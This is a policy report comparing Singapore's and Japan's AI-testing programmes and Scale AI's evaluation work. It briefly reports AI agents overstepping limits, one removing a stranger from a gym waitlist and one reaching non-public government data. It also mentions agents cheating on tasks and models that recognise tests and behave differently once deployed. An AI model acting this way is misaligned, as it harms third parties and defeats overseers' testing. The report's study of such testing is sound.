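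| Risk | Example at a hospital | How to test the product's output |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It invents a dose | Ask questions inside and outside the product's subject |
| Bias in decision making | It ranks equally ill patients differently by ethnicity | Compare results across groups; change one attribute and see whether the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | It produces hateful remarks | Record what kinds appear, how often, and how easily testers can elicit them |
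| Data leakage | It reveals another patient's record | Do the same for each type of sensitive data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It obeys an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter | Attack it through the user's message and through documents it reads |

IMDA also recommends that tests for undesirable content and data leakage check whether the product still helps people with harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. If the output is poor, testers examine parts of the product, such as the filters or the document search, to find the cause.

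The July 2025 rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* took four main risks from the draft kit and mentioned unfair treatment only as something to consider for particular uses. The final kit added bias as a fifth main risk. It recommends no ready-made benchmark for bias, because what counts as fair differs from one use to another. The addition widened the kit but hardly moved Singapore away from what governments meant by "AI safety" in 2023, when the British institute's first priorities already included biased outputs.

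Under IMDA's definition, a product reaches "baseline safety and reliability" when it meets thresholds set by the company responsible for it. IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a customer-enquiry bot. That is sensible advice for engineers, but one company may call its product safe at a score that another would count as a failure, and customers can't see the difference unless both publish their thresholds.

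None of the five is itself a frontier risk. Undesirable content could include instructions for a weapon, but counting bad answers does not measure how much a model would help someone build the weapon.

Singapore wants other countries to test in similar ways. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

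### The Sandbox and the accredited testers

In July 2025 IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Engagements last up to three months and lead to a published case study but no regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that 30 applications from 14 sectors had been tested by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The new products included a recruitment agent, a chatbot that gives children emotional support, and a voice program that medical students use to practise talking to patients. The voice program's testers considered all five of the kit's risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*.

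The Sandbox's terms suited both the testing firms and the companies whose products they tested. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation offered testing firms introductions to potential customers and a chance to try their methods on real products. They were also working on a plan to pay part of the testers' fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. Each company and its tester keep the results confidential unless they agree to share them with a regulator. Confidentiality probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also means that 30 tests have produced almost no public evidence about how safe the products are, although they have led to published advice on testing methods.

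The companies in the pilot also wanted a way to show which testers were competent, and they suggested an accreditation framework. Officials already had this in mind when the pilot began, as the Foundation had listed "a foundation for potential accreditation programmes" among its intended outcomes. The scheme that followed therefore can't be credited simply to the testing firms.

Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026 at the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a two-day meeting of more than 100 researchers and AI developers (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (EDB, 2026) also places the announcement at the exchange. Although the programme is meant to help businesses choose a supplier, Teo launched it at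 a conference on frontier research.

To become accredited, a firm must show that it can do the tests it sells, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The Foundation also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation is free, lasts a year and may bring more introductions to customers. The published criteria don't include a separate check of impartiality, which accreditors in Britain assess along with competence. Impartiality matters because testers depend on income from the companies they test.

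The first five accredited firms, announced on 14 October 2026, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that all five had already tested products in the pilot or the Sandbox. That experience is reasonable evidence of competence in a young industry. But IMDA and its subsidiary had found clients for these firms, and they judged the firms against guidelines they had written themselves. An accreditor with no stake in the programme's success would be more convincing.

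AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation doesn't qualify a firm to test every kind of AI system. The AI Verify Foundation adds that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a tested system is completely safe, and doesn't cover changes made after a test. A buyer who reads these warnings has little reason to treat accreditation as reassurance about catastrophic misuse.

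### Singapore's frontier work

The exchange where Teo announced the scheme belongs to a different part of Singapore's policy. At the first such exchange, in April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries worked on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research problems. The paper covers only general-purpose AI and sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Even so, its abstract explains "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", words that would suit the hospital's application equally well.

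*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), the second Consensus, came out of the May 2026 exchange and had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Much of the agenda concerns frontier risk. The contributors want studies of how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems developers now use to supervise other AI systems. Some priorities are closer to consumer protection, such as harm to users' mental health, and others concern the unreliability of AI agents, which the contributors regard as a barrier to adoption. The Consensus does not commit anyone to funding the research.

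Singapore has also tested models directly. The second initiative of February 2025 was a joint testing report with Japan, produced through the international network of safety institutes, which has since changed its name. Experts from the network checked whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. They covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. For the third initiative, people from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. (The ministry's release gives the number of participants as over 50, and IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) gives it as over 350.)

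In these two exercises, public bodies tested models, but they weren't mainly testing for frontier risk either. Weak safeguards in Farsi could matter to someone seeking help with a weapon, but none of the three "AI safety initiatives" set out to measure dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The government does treat frontier risk as a separate subject in its diplomacy. At the United Nations in September 2026, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A month later the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety that countries should share lessons from serious incidents. He proposed an international pilot for reporting them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international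 AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### What product testing and frontier work share

Some people work on both chatbot testing and the 2026 Consensus. Lee Wan Sie, executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, sits on the Consensus steering committee, and IMDA staff ran much of its secretariat. Bengio and colleagues also list contributors from AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, three of the five accredited firms, and from Dynamo AI, which tested a product in the Sandbox. They are a handful of the more than 100 contributors, and the agenda they signed is still largely about severe risks. Testing firms attended the meeting, but there is no sign that they changed its priorities.

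It is harder to judge whether product testing has taken money from frontier research. IMDA organised the 2026 exchange, with support from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the social enterprise Concordia AI, and it also runs the Sandbox. The published terms of the Sandbox and the accreditation programme don't include budgets.

In 2025 the methods used to test company chatbots had little in common with frontier evaluations. Resaro's method for scoring travel answers took nothing from them. Resaro did cite the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of risks from general-purpose AI, as its model for identifying risks and then assessing them, but risk managers in every industry begin that way.

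The methods became more similar in 2026, partly because Singapore's AI Safety Institute moved towards testing products. Its 2024 red-teaming challenge had tested models for stereotypes, but its 2026 challenge tested applications for data leakage, which is one of the Starter Kit's five risks. The institute and its Korean counterpart also examined whether AI agents could finish routine office tasks without leaking data, as described on the page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

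| Programme | Harms | Object of the test | Tester | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The kit's risks, plus those of the particular use | Finished applications | Commercial firms | The company improves or deploys its product |
| Joint tests with Japan | Crime, intellectual property, privacy, jailbreaking | Models in ten languages | Experts from safety institutes | Better test methods |
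| Joint tests with Korea | Data leakage | AI agents | Two safety institutes | Evidence of where agents leak data |

AI agents brought the two kinds of work closer still. In October 2026 IMDA launched a second starter kit, for agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Ng gave recent incidents as the reason. An experimental OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Another agent, asked to book a gym class, had exploited a flaw in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. The two agents did much the same thing, although the first incident could appear in a report on frontier risk and the second is a product fault.

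IMDA developed the new kit in consultation with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Google and Microsoft. Testers examine the agent's logs as well as its final result. A test of the result alone would have recorded the gym booking as a success. The testers check which tools the agent used, what information it read, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

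Frontier evaluators need the same kind of evidence when they study loss of control, so firms that learn to read agents' logs could become useful to them. But the firms may need the evaluators' help first. Bengio and colleagues warn that models' growing ability to recognise tests already makes safety testing harder in practice. An agent built on such a model could respect every permission during an accredited firm's tests and behave differently once deployed, and the firm's logs would show nothing wrong.

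## Japan defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency

Japan's AI Safety Institute, Singapore's partner in testing models across ten languages, has published a formal definition of AI safety. It wrote the definition for a testing guide in September 2024, seven months after the government set up the institute. The current English edition, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), defines AI safety as a state that combines safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. Safety and fairness reduce the physical, psychological, economic and other risks to society from using AI. Privacy protection prevents the misuse of personal data, and security guards against dangers such as attacks. Transparency means that people can check a system and get appropriate information about it. The definition is based on a "human-centric" approach, which mainly means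 respecting human rights.

"Safety" is therefore one part of "AI safety". It means avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment, which is close to the older engineering definition. Japanese readers can tell the two terms apart more easily, because the institute uses the ordinary word *anzensei* for the part and *sēfuti*, borrowed from English, for the whole. If the hospital's chatbot gives the right dose but cannot show its source, it may have *anzensei* and still fall short of *sēfuti*.

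### Ten perspectives, mostly about products

To turn the definition into tests, the institute collected topics from Japanese, American, British and Singaporean publications and kept those related to at least one part of the definition. It organized them into ten "evaluation perspectives", each with sample test questions. The last column of this table is an interpretation, since the institute does not divide the perspectives this way.

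| Perspective | Example of a test question | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does the system withhold information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism, or biological or nuclear weapons? | Both |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Do its answers match the documents it retrieved? | Product QA |
| Fairness and inclusion | Does an answer stay the same when a personal attribute that shouldn't matter changes? | Product QA |
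| High-risk and unintended use | Does it avoid harmful output when someone uses it for another purpose? | Both |
| Privacy | Can someone recover personal data from its training material by analysing its answers? | Product QA |
| Security | Can an attacker get past its defences and operate the systems behind it? | Both |
| Explainability | Does it show the basis for its answer? | Product QA |
| Robustness | Does it answer consistently when asked the same thing repeatedly? | Product QA |
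| Data quality | Is the data accurate and uncorrupted? | Product QA |
| Verifiability | Do logs and technical documents allow others to check how it works? | Both |

A product tester would recognise nearly all of this. Under fairness and inclusion, the institute suggests scoring whether the output is grammatical and easy to read. Under security, it suggests checking whether the system slows down when someone sends it many requests that take a lot of computation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety would generally exclude a test for slow replies, but Japan's can include one if an attacker might cause the delay.

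The guide overlaps less with frontier risk than the table may suggest. The weapons question tests only whether a system refuses, as in Singapore's kit. None of the sample questions covers self-replication or deceiving human operators, two of the British institute's first priorities. The Japanese institute also limited its guide mainly to direct effects on a system's end users, because experts were still debating how to evaluate wider effects on society. People killed in an attack that a chatbot's user planned would therefore fall outside the guide's main scope.

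Japan's definition is therefore broader than its tests, as Britain's was at first. But Britain tested mostly for frontier risk, while the Japanese institute wrote tests mostly for everyday product failures.

The institute expects a company's own development managers to do most of the testing. They check the data first, then the model, then the whole product. Outside testers play a "complementary role", although the institute hopes that third-party evaluation will develop as auditing did in accounting. The company uses the test results to improve its system and does not receive a certificate.

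### What version 1.20 added for AI agents

In March 2025, the institute extended the guide to systems that handle images, and in July 2026 to AI agents. For the second revision (version 1.20), it gathered more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's official summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026). It then added questions about agents to eight of the guide's ten perspectives. Under security, for instance, testers now check that an agent can reach only the information and tools it needs.

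The institute also added a heading, "observation and control", with two perspectives that apply only to agents. The first, autonomous behaviour, is about keeping an agent from departing from its goals. Testers check whether people can observe and control risky actions such as deleting files, gaining higher permissions or running heavy computations. For the second, interaction with the outside environment, testers check whether the agent sends harmful requests to other systems or leaks confidential information. The agent that exploited the gym's booking system would probably have failed this check. For agents that operate physical devices, the aim is also to prevent injuries and property damage.

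These additions bring the guide closer to frontier work on loss of control. One new question, under explainability, is whether observers can notice an agent's goal changing as it reasons through many steps. The scope now includes direct effects on the networks, databases and outside services that a system uses, but still excludes wider effects on other people and society. Although the institute has moved its tests towards frontier risk, it has not changed its definition of "AI safety" since 2024.

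The institute also has some contact with frontier developers. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cyber security (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました*, 2026). The two agreed to exchange views, including on safety in particular industries.

### Where the definition came from

The institute drew the definition from the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries issued in April 2024. It kept six of the guidelines' ten principles: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It left out education, fair competition and innovation, which the ministries had not listed among the matters everyone in the supply chain should tackle together. It also left out accountability, which it thought companies could achieve largely by checking those six and making clear who is responsible for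 what.

The institute also cited the Japanese government's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI for the meaning of "human-centric". Its note that risks can be physical, psychological or economic comes from the British institute's founding document.

This history makes Japan the main counterexample to the claim that testing companies widened the term "AI safety". Fairness, privacy and transparency were already official principles for AI, and Britain had already given its safety institute a broad definition. In April 2024 safety was one of ten principles on the Japanese government's list. By September, officials at Japan's institute were using "AI safety" as the name for six of them.

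The institute had contact with testing companies around the time it wrote the guide. The 2026 summary lists five testing tools that the institute studied for the guide. Three came from the companies Citadel AI, Robust Intelligence and Arize, and the other two came from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the British institute. In July 2024, two months before the guide appeared, a group of companies formed to promote AI quality management. Its founding members included people from Citadel AI and the Japanese safety institute, according to the group's announcement, AIQMI (2024). These contacts may have affected the choice of test questions, but they cannot explain the six principles, which the ministries had already published in April.

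The definition may change, because the institute intends to revise its guide as the ministries revise theirs. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that a new edition of the business guidelines is due in March 2027. The draft plan would set out how developers, providers and users should limit an AI agent's permissions and stop it when something goes wrong.

### Health companies apply the definition

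Companies have had much more say in how to apply the definition. In March 2025 the institute set up a working group, mostly from the private sector, to try out safety evaluation in real businesses. The Japan AI Safety Institute's plan for the group, *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025), repeats the 2024 definition and presents testing as a way to get more companies to use AI. According to the plan, many companies hesitate because nobody has settled how much checking is enough. The group aims to reduce risks to a level society accepts rather than eliminate them. It has subgroups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a standard).

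Ubie, which develops AI questionnaires for patients, leads the healthcare subgroup, as its employees 井上 and 風間 explain in *ヘルスケアSWG活動報告* (2026). In April 2026 the subgroup published the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026). The guide applies the ten perspectives to text-based products such as health chatbots, mental health apps and tools that summarise medical literature. Under the guide, companies should test the complete product, including its database, user interface and disclaimers. The intended readers include quality assurance engineers, whose listed duties are product quality assurance, planning and running tests, and red teaming. The subgroup also covers the use of outside evaluation and third-party certification.

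The guide excludes software that legally counts as a medical device, such as tools that support diagnosis, because Japan's law on medicines and medical devices already requires approval or certification. Some of the products most able to injure patients therefore fall under an older safety regime rather than the "AI safety" guide. But a chatbot sold for general health information may in effect become a diagnostic tool if patients rely on it for diagnoses, and the subgroup treats this as a risk that companies should plan for.

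Ubie also leads a working group in the Japan Digital Health Alliance (JaDHA), an industry body of about 100 companies. The alliance had already written a voluntary guide to generative AI for health businesses, according to an article by a Ubie employee in INNERVISION (2026). Companies that sell health products have therefore helped write the criteria for judging those products, which gives them real influence over what "safe" means in practice. But they took the ten perspectives from the institute. Their interests also differ from those of testing companies, which gain from selling more tests, while product makers gain from tests that are clear and cheap.

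The robotics subgroup includes the Japan Quality Assurance Organization, which sells certification. *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (中坊, 2026) lists it as a member alongside manufacturers such as Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Mitsubishi Electric. Membership gives the organization an early view of the rules, but the subgroup began work after the institute had defined AI safety.

### Citadel AI's state-funded work

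Citadel AI, founded in Tokyo in December 2020, has the clearest commercial interest. It sells software that tests AI systems during development and monitors them in use. In a presentation in early 2024, the company advertised itself as improving "AI quality" (Citadel AI, 2024). By October 2025, it described its product as covering everything "from AI safety to AI security" in its slides *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (2025). This suggests the company adopted the government's vocabulary, although it gave the later talk at a symposium on AI safety, where it would naturally use the term.

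The October talk was about a state-funded project. The industry ministry planned it in January 2025 to develop the core methods for AI safety standards and promote them internationally (経済産業省, *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発構想*, 2025). NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research, managed the work and chose Citadel AI, another company called Corpy, and the public research institute AIST to carry it out (NEDO, *「ＡＩの安全性確保に関する研究開発・検証等の推進事業／AI セーフティ強化に関する研究開発」実施予定先一覧*). The ministry had set the project's aims before NEDO chose the companies, and the safety institute had published its definition earlier still.

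Citadel AI interviewed 28 companies that were already using generative AI. The companies could easily build a demonstration but struggled to turn it into a service. A typical complaint was that they couldn't tell how much testing was enough. Citadel AI's examples were of ordinary business failures: a chatbot that misinforms customers about compensation, a contract tool that cites a law that doesn't exist, and employees who type confidential information into a chatbot. The consequences it listed were lawsuits, leaks and damage to the brand.

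Citadel AI had planned to develop metrics for the project, but concluded from the interviews that general-purpose metrics would be hard to create because each use needs different tests. It recommended that companies start with a small test set and enlarge it as they improve the product. NEDO announced the results on 28 May 2026 in a release titled *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (PR Times, 2026). Citadel AI had produced a practical guide with case studies, and a chatbot that explains local government procedures to foreign residents and shows its sources. Corpy had written a procedure for testing generative AI in line with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and tried it on a customer-support system that interprets images.

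Citadel AI may profit from this work. It received public money to interview potential customers, and it advised companies to evaluate their systems continuously, which is what its software does. The advice is still sensible, and Citadel AI's conclusion about metrics would make it harder for anyone to sell a single safety score.

The most striking relabelling in the safety project was of AIST's guidelines on "quality management", which NEDO describes in its release as a core achievement of the project. The guidelines cover systems that take in images and text, and sort these systems into four levels by how well they connect what is in an image with what is in the text. For example, a developer of software that inspects photographs of ageing bridges would decide which level the job requires and test for it. The document's title, *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), contains the Japanese word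 for quality but not the one for safety.

AIST had worked on AI quality since about 2015 and published its first guideline in 2020, as its researcher 大岩 (2026) explains in *AIセーフティに関する取り組み*. Five years later, the state was funding the same line of work as AI safety. This is good evidence that product quality assurance came to be classed as safety in Japan, but a ministry and a public laboratory made that change. Other parts of the project fit the older engineering definition better. AIST built a dataset of falls and stumbles for testing systems that watch over people in homes and nursing facilities, and worked with the University of the Ryukyus on what should happen when a doctor and an AI disagree about a medical image.

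Public bodies also had commercial reasons. An AIST standards officer told the government's consumer commission that he wanted to define how much checking is enough, so that Japan could lead the AI business through its strength in "quality" (妹尾 (2025), in *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて*). A month later the cabinet adopted a national AI plan built around "trustworthy AI". According to slides from JaDHA (2026), the plan's strategy is for Japan's AI industry to win by combining innovation with safety.

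## Scale AI and other testing companies: what they sell and what they ask of governments

Scale AI took on a larger government role than Citadel AI, which did research for the Japanese government. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale, based in San Francisco, mainly sells the data that developers use to train AI models, and testing is a second line of business. If testing companies have pulled safety institutes towards product checking, one would expect to see it in Scale's work with the US institute.

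### An agreement about maths, reasoning and coding

Under the agreement, Scale's research lab and the institute would develop tests together. Any developer could then volunteer a model, and Scale would run the tests. The developer would decide whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Before the agreement, the institute's voluntary testing had involved only large companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements in August 2024.

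In its announcement, Scale AI named maths, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, but did not name a harm that the tests would look for. The company compared the tests to college readiness tests because they would tell developers how their models perform in the real world, and suggested that developers could use the findings to improve performance before release. The testers examine a general-purpose model by itself, as frontier evaluators do, but the developer uses the score much as the hospital would use its chatbot's error rate.

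A safety institute has some reason to use such tests, because coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks and it is useful for officials to know how capable models are. But a maths score does not measure danger, and Scale made almost the same point a year later.

The company could have offered something closer to frontier risk. The same announcement lists the lab's earlier work, including WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity and cyber security, and a method for attacking AI systems that browse the web. It also mentions Humanity's Last Exam, a reasoning test that Scale built with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Tests of hazardous knowledge need to be replaced often. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in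 the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

Scale also argued that outside testing would save public money, because governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and would probably not meet demand. The American government has not entirely followed this advice. In July 2026 NIST, the institute's parent agency, opened a testing platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Outside organisations can supply data and tasks, and developers submit their models. NIST promises to keep the data from being used for training.

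### The first published test, 20 months later

In July 2025, Scale described itself as a "voluntary testing platform" for developers, without naming any that had used it. The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026 and does not cover maths or coding.

DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on topics such as designing molecules and purifying substances. An answer to one of them could help either a graduate student or someone making a weapon. Many older safety tests consist of openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Its researchers tried the questions on more than 30 models.

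*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best model about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and 48% with one. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and then answered it anyway. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

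The gain from 32% to 48% is a measure of uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, and uplift is central to frontier testing. But Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, and the participants had chemistry degrees. With help, they also scored no better than the average model did alone, so they may mostly have been passing on its answers. The scores also don't show whether they could carry out a synthesis in a laboratory.

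The government chose chemistry as the subject of the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked officials which area of national security to begin with. Staff at the institute (since renamed) and other government experts then helped to decide the test's scope and categories of question. The agreement had named maths and coding, but it led to a test for frontier risk, and officials appear to have steered it there. This is some evidence against the idea that Scale was drawing the institute towards product QA.

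### Meta buys 49% of the tester

Four months after the agreement, Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. It paid around $15 billion in cash for non-voting shares, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's "superintelligence" unit. He was to keep his seat on Scale's board, according to Nguyen's *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (2025).

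Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Meta would get no "preferential access" and would remain an ordinary customer (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025)). But Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, according to a Reuters report cited by Verdict. Google had accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale, though it had begun to do so before the deal (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025)).

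These customers were buying training data, so their departure does not show that anyone doubted Scale's tests. But the voluntary scheme depended on developers handing over their models, including some unreleased ones, and a developer that will not trust Scale with its data contracts has little reason to trust it with its models.

Scale had a conflict of interest long before Meta's investment. Wang (2023) told a Senate forum that Scale's services powered every leading language model, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, through fine-tuning (further training on selected data), red teaming or testing. Brennan, testifying for the company in the House, made a similar claim about nearly all the leading models. Scale could therefore end up testing a model it had helped to train. Losing Google and OpenAI as customers may have reduced this problem, since Scale now depends less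 on money from companies it might have to test. But Meta's investment created a new conflict, because Meta owns nearly half of Scale and competes with most of the other companies Scale might test.

### What Scale asked for next

In October 2025, Scale signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. They planned joint red teaming and new benchmarks for frontier systems, and international standards to make AI "robust, fair, and transparent". Scale AI (2025) adds that the partnership would "inform the implementation" of the AI Basic Act, South Korea's main AI law. A testing company thus had a written role in advising on how to carry out a law, though the memorandum does not show whether Scale changed any rules.

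Scale's most ambitious proposal came in May 2026. A month earlier Anthropic had released a model that it said could write tools for breaking into well-protected systems, and had itself decided who got early access. Scale argued in Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that Washington needed an independent way to find out what such models can do. Under its plan:

- government agencies name the risks they want evaluated, such as help with pathogens or attacks on the power grid;
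- outside evaluators, which Scale calls "the backbone", build and run the tests;
- developers give the evaluators access before release;
- agencies interpret the results and warn those who need to prepare.

Scale said this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. It also wanted the United States to be able to evaluate a new Chinese model within days.

The plan departs from the 2025 agreement in two important ways. Scale now says that general capability tests show whether a model is powerful but not whether it could help an adversary make a pathogen. It also sees the developer's freedom to decide what to test and disclose as a flaw in the system, though it had presented that freedom as a convenience in 2025. Both changes bring Scale closer to what people worried about frontier risk have long wanted. They would also increase the need for evaluators like Scale. Scale promises that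 its framework would allow impartial evaluation but does not mention Meta's stake in the company.

Scale's newest benchmark, NDM Bench, is harder to classify. Scale built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, to examine how models answer questions about nuclear policy. Scale AI writes in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions, and that governments should understand how models behave before using them to inform real ones. The possible harm is extreme, but the benchmark tests what a buyer would want to know, which is whether the product gives suitable advice.

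### What the firms call "safety"

Scale's vocabulary has changed with its customers. In February 2024, when it began testing language models for the Pentagon, Scale AI compared the work to ordinary product testing, which ensures that goods "meet safety requirements for market readiness", and added that nobody had yet codified AI safety standards. The comparison is perhaps the clearest example of a testing company presenting product QA as the model for AI safety. That July, Karunamurthy (2024), testifying for Scale to a House committee, spoke of "model safety and performance", and Scale AI's product page offers developers a breakdown of their models' "performance and safety". By May 2026, when officials were talking about national security, Scale set out its whole evaluation plan without using the word "safety".

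Other firms mean different things by the word "safety", or avoid it. Gray Swan publishes the results of what it calls "safety tests" of frontier models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Schellman, which audits companies' cyber security, sells "AI assurance services", according to the note on its chief executive in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Resaro and Citadel AI test business applications in Singapore and Japan, and their work is closer to product quality assurance.

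| Firm | Its words for the work | Problems it tests for or warns about |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | "Performance and safety" | General ability; hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security |
| Gray Swan | "Safety tests" | Help with chemical and biological weapons; agents that cheat |
| Citadel AI | "AI quality" in 2024; "from AI safety to AI security" in 2025 | False answers to customers; invented laws; leaked business information |
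| Resaro | "Performance", in its airline test | Inaccurate and incomplete answers |
| Schellman | "AI assurance services" | Weaknesses in security and technology |

The table compares wording, not the quality of each company's testing. It shows that a company can sell tests without adopting a broad meaning of safety. Gray Swan, a commercial firm, uses the word mostly for severe misuse. In its results from November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure how well safeguards hold, not how much a model's help would increase someone's ability to make such weapons.

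Gray Swan's "loss of control" category also includes a test of how often agents cheat to finish everyday tasks. Singapore's testers would treat the same behaviour as a product defect, as with the gym-booking agent. Gray Swan is using the language of frontier risk for a fairly ordinary fault, although cheating on small tasks may also be a warning that an agent would cheat on larger ones.

### Requests, contacts and coincidences

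Scale's lobbying is much easier to document than its effect on policy. In October 2024 Scale AI (2024) asked the leaders of Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute in law. It wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and thought the institute, "if structured properly", could develop standards for responsible use. Four months later the institute signed its agreement with Scale.

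Fenkell told FedScoop that the idea for the partnership came from Scale's contact with the institute when it was first set up. Scale later lobbied for the institute's survival, which shows it had an interest in the institute. This isn't evidence that the letter won Scale the agreement, since Scale sent the letter to Congress and the institute chose its own partners.

People have also moved between Scale and government. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Kratsios told Congress that rules should depend on the use and the sector and rest on "high quality testing and evaluation", with stricter tests for medical diagnosis than for film recommendations. Scale's 2024 letter takes a similar position on regulating uses. Christina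 Knight moved the other way, from senior policy adviser at the institute to Scale's lead for machine learning safety and evaluations, according to *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). These moves show that Scale has had access to government, but not that it influenced what officials wrote.

Scale has claimed influence over the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. In *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), the company wrote that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" what it had recommended to Kratsios's office. The claim is weak on testing, because Scale mentioned evaluation only once in its public summary of those recommendations, as a skill that workers would need. The summary dealt with export controls, selling American technology abroad, government use of AI and light regulation.

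The plan aims to build a national "evaluations ecosystem", according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, it calls evaluations a tool for measuring "AI reliability and performance in regulated industries". This is product quality assurance, though the quoted passage does not call it safety. The White House dealt separately with national security risks from frontier models, and its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also told the renamed institute to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

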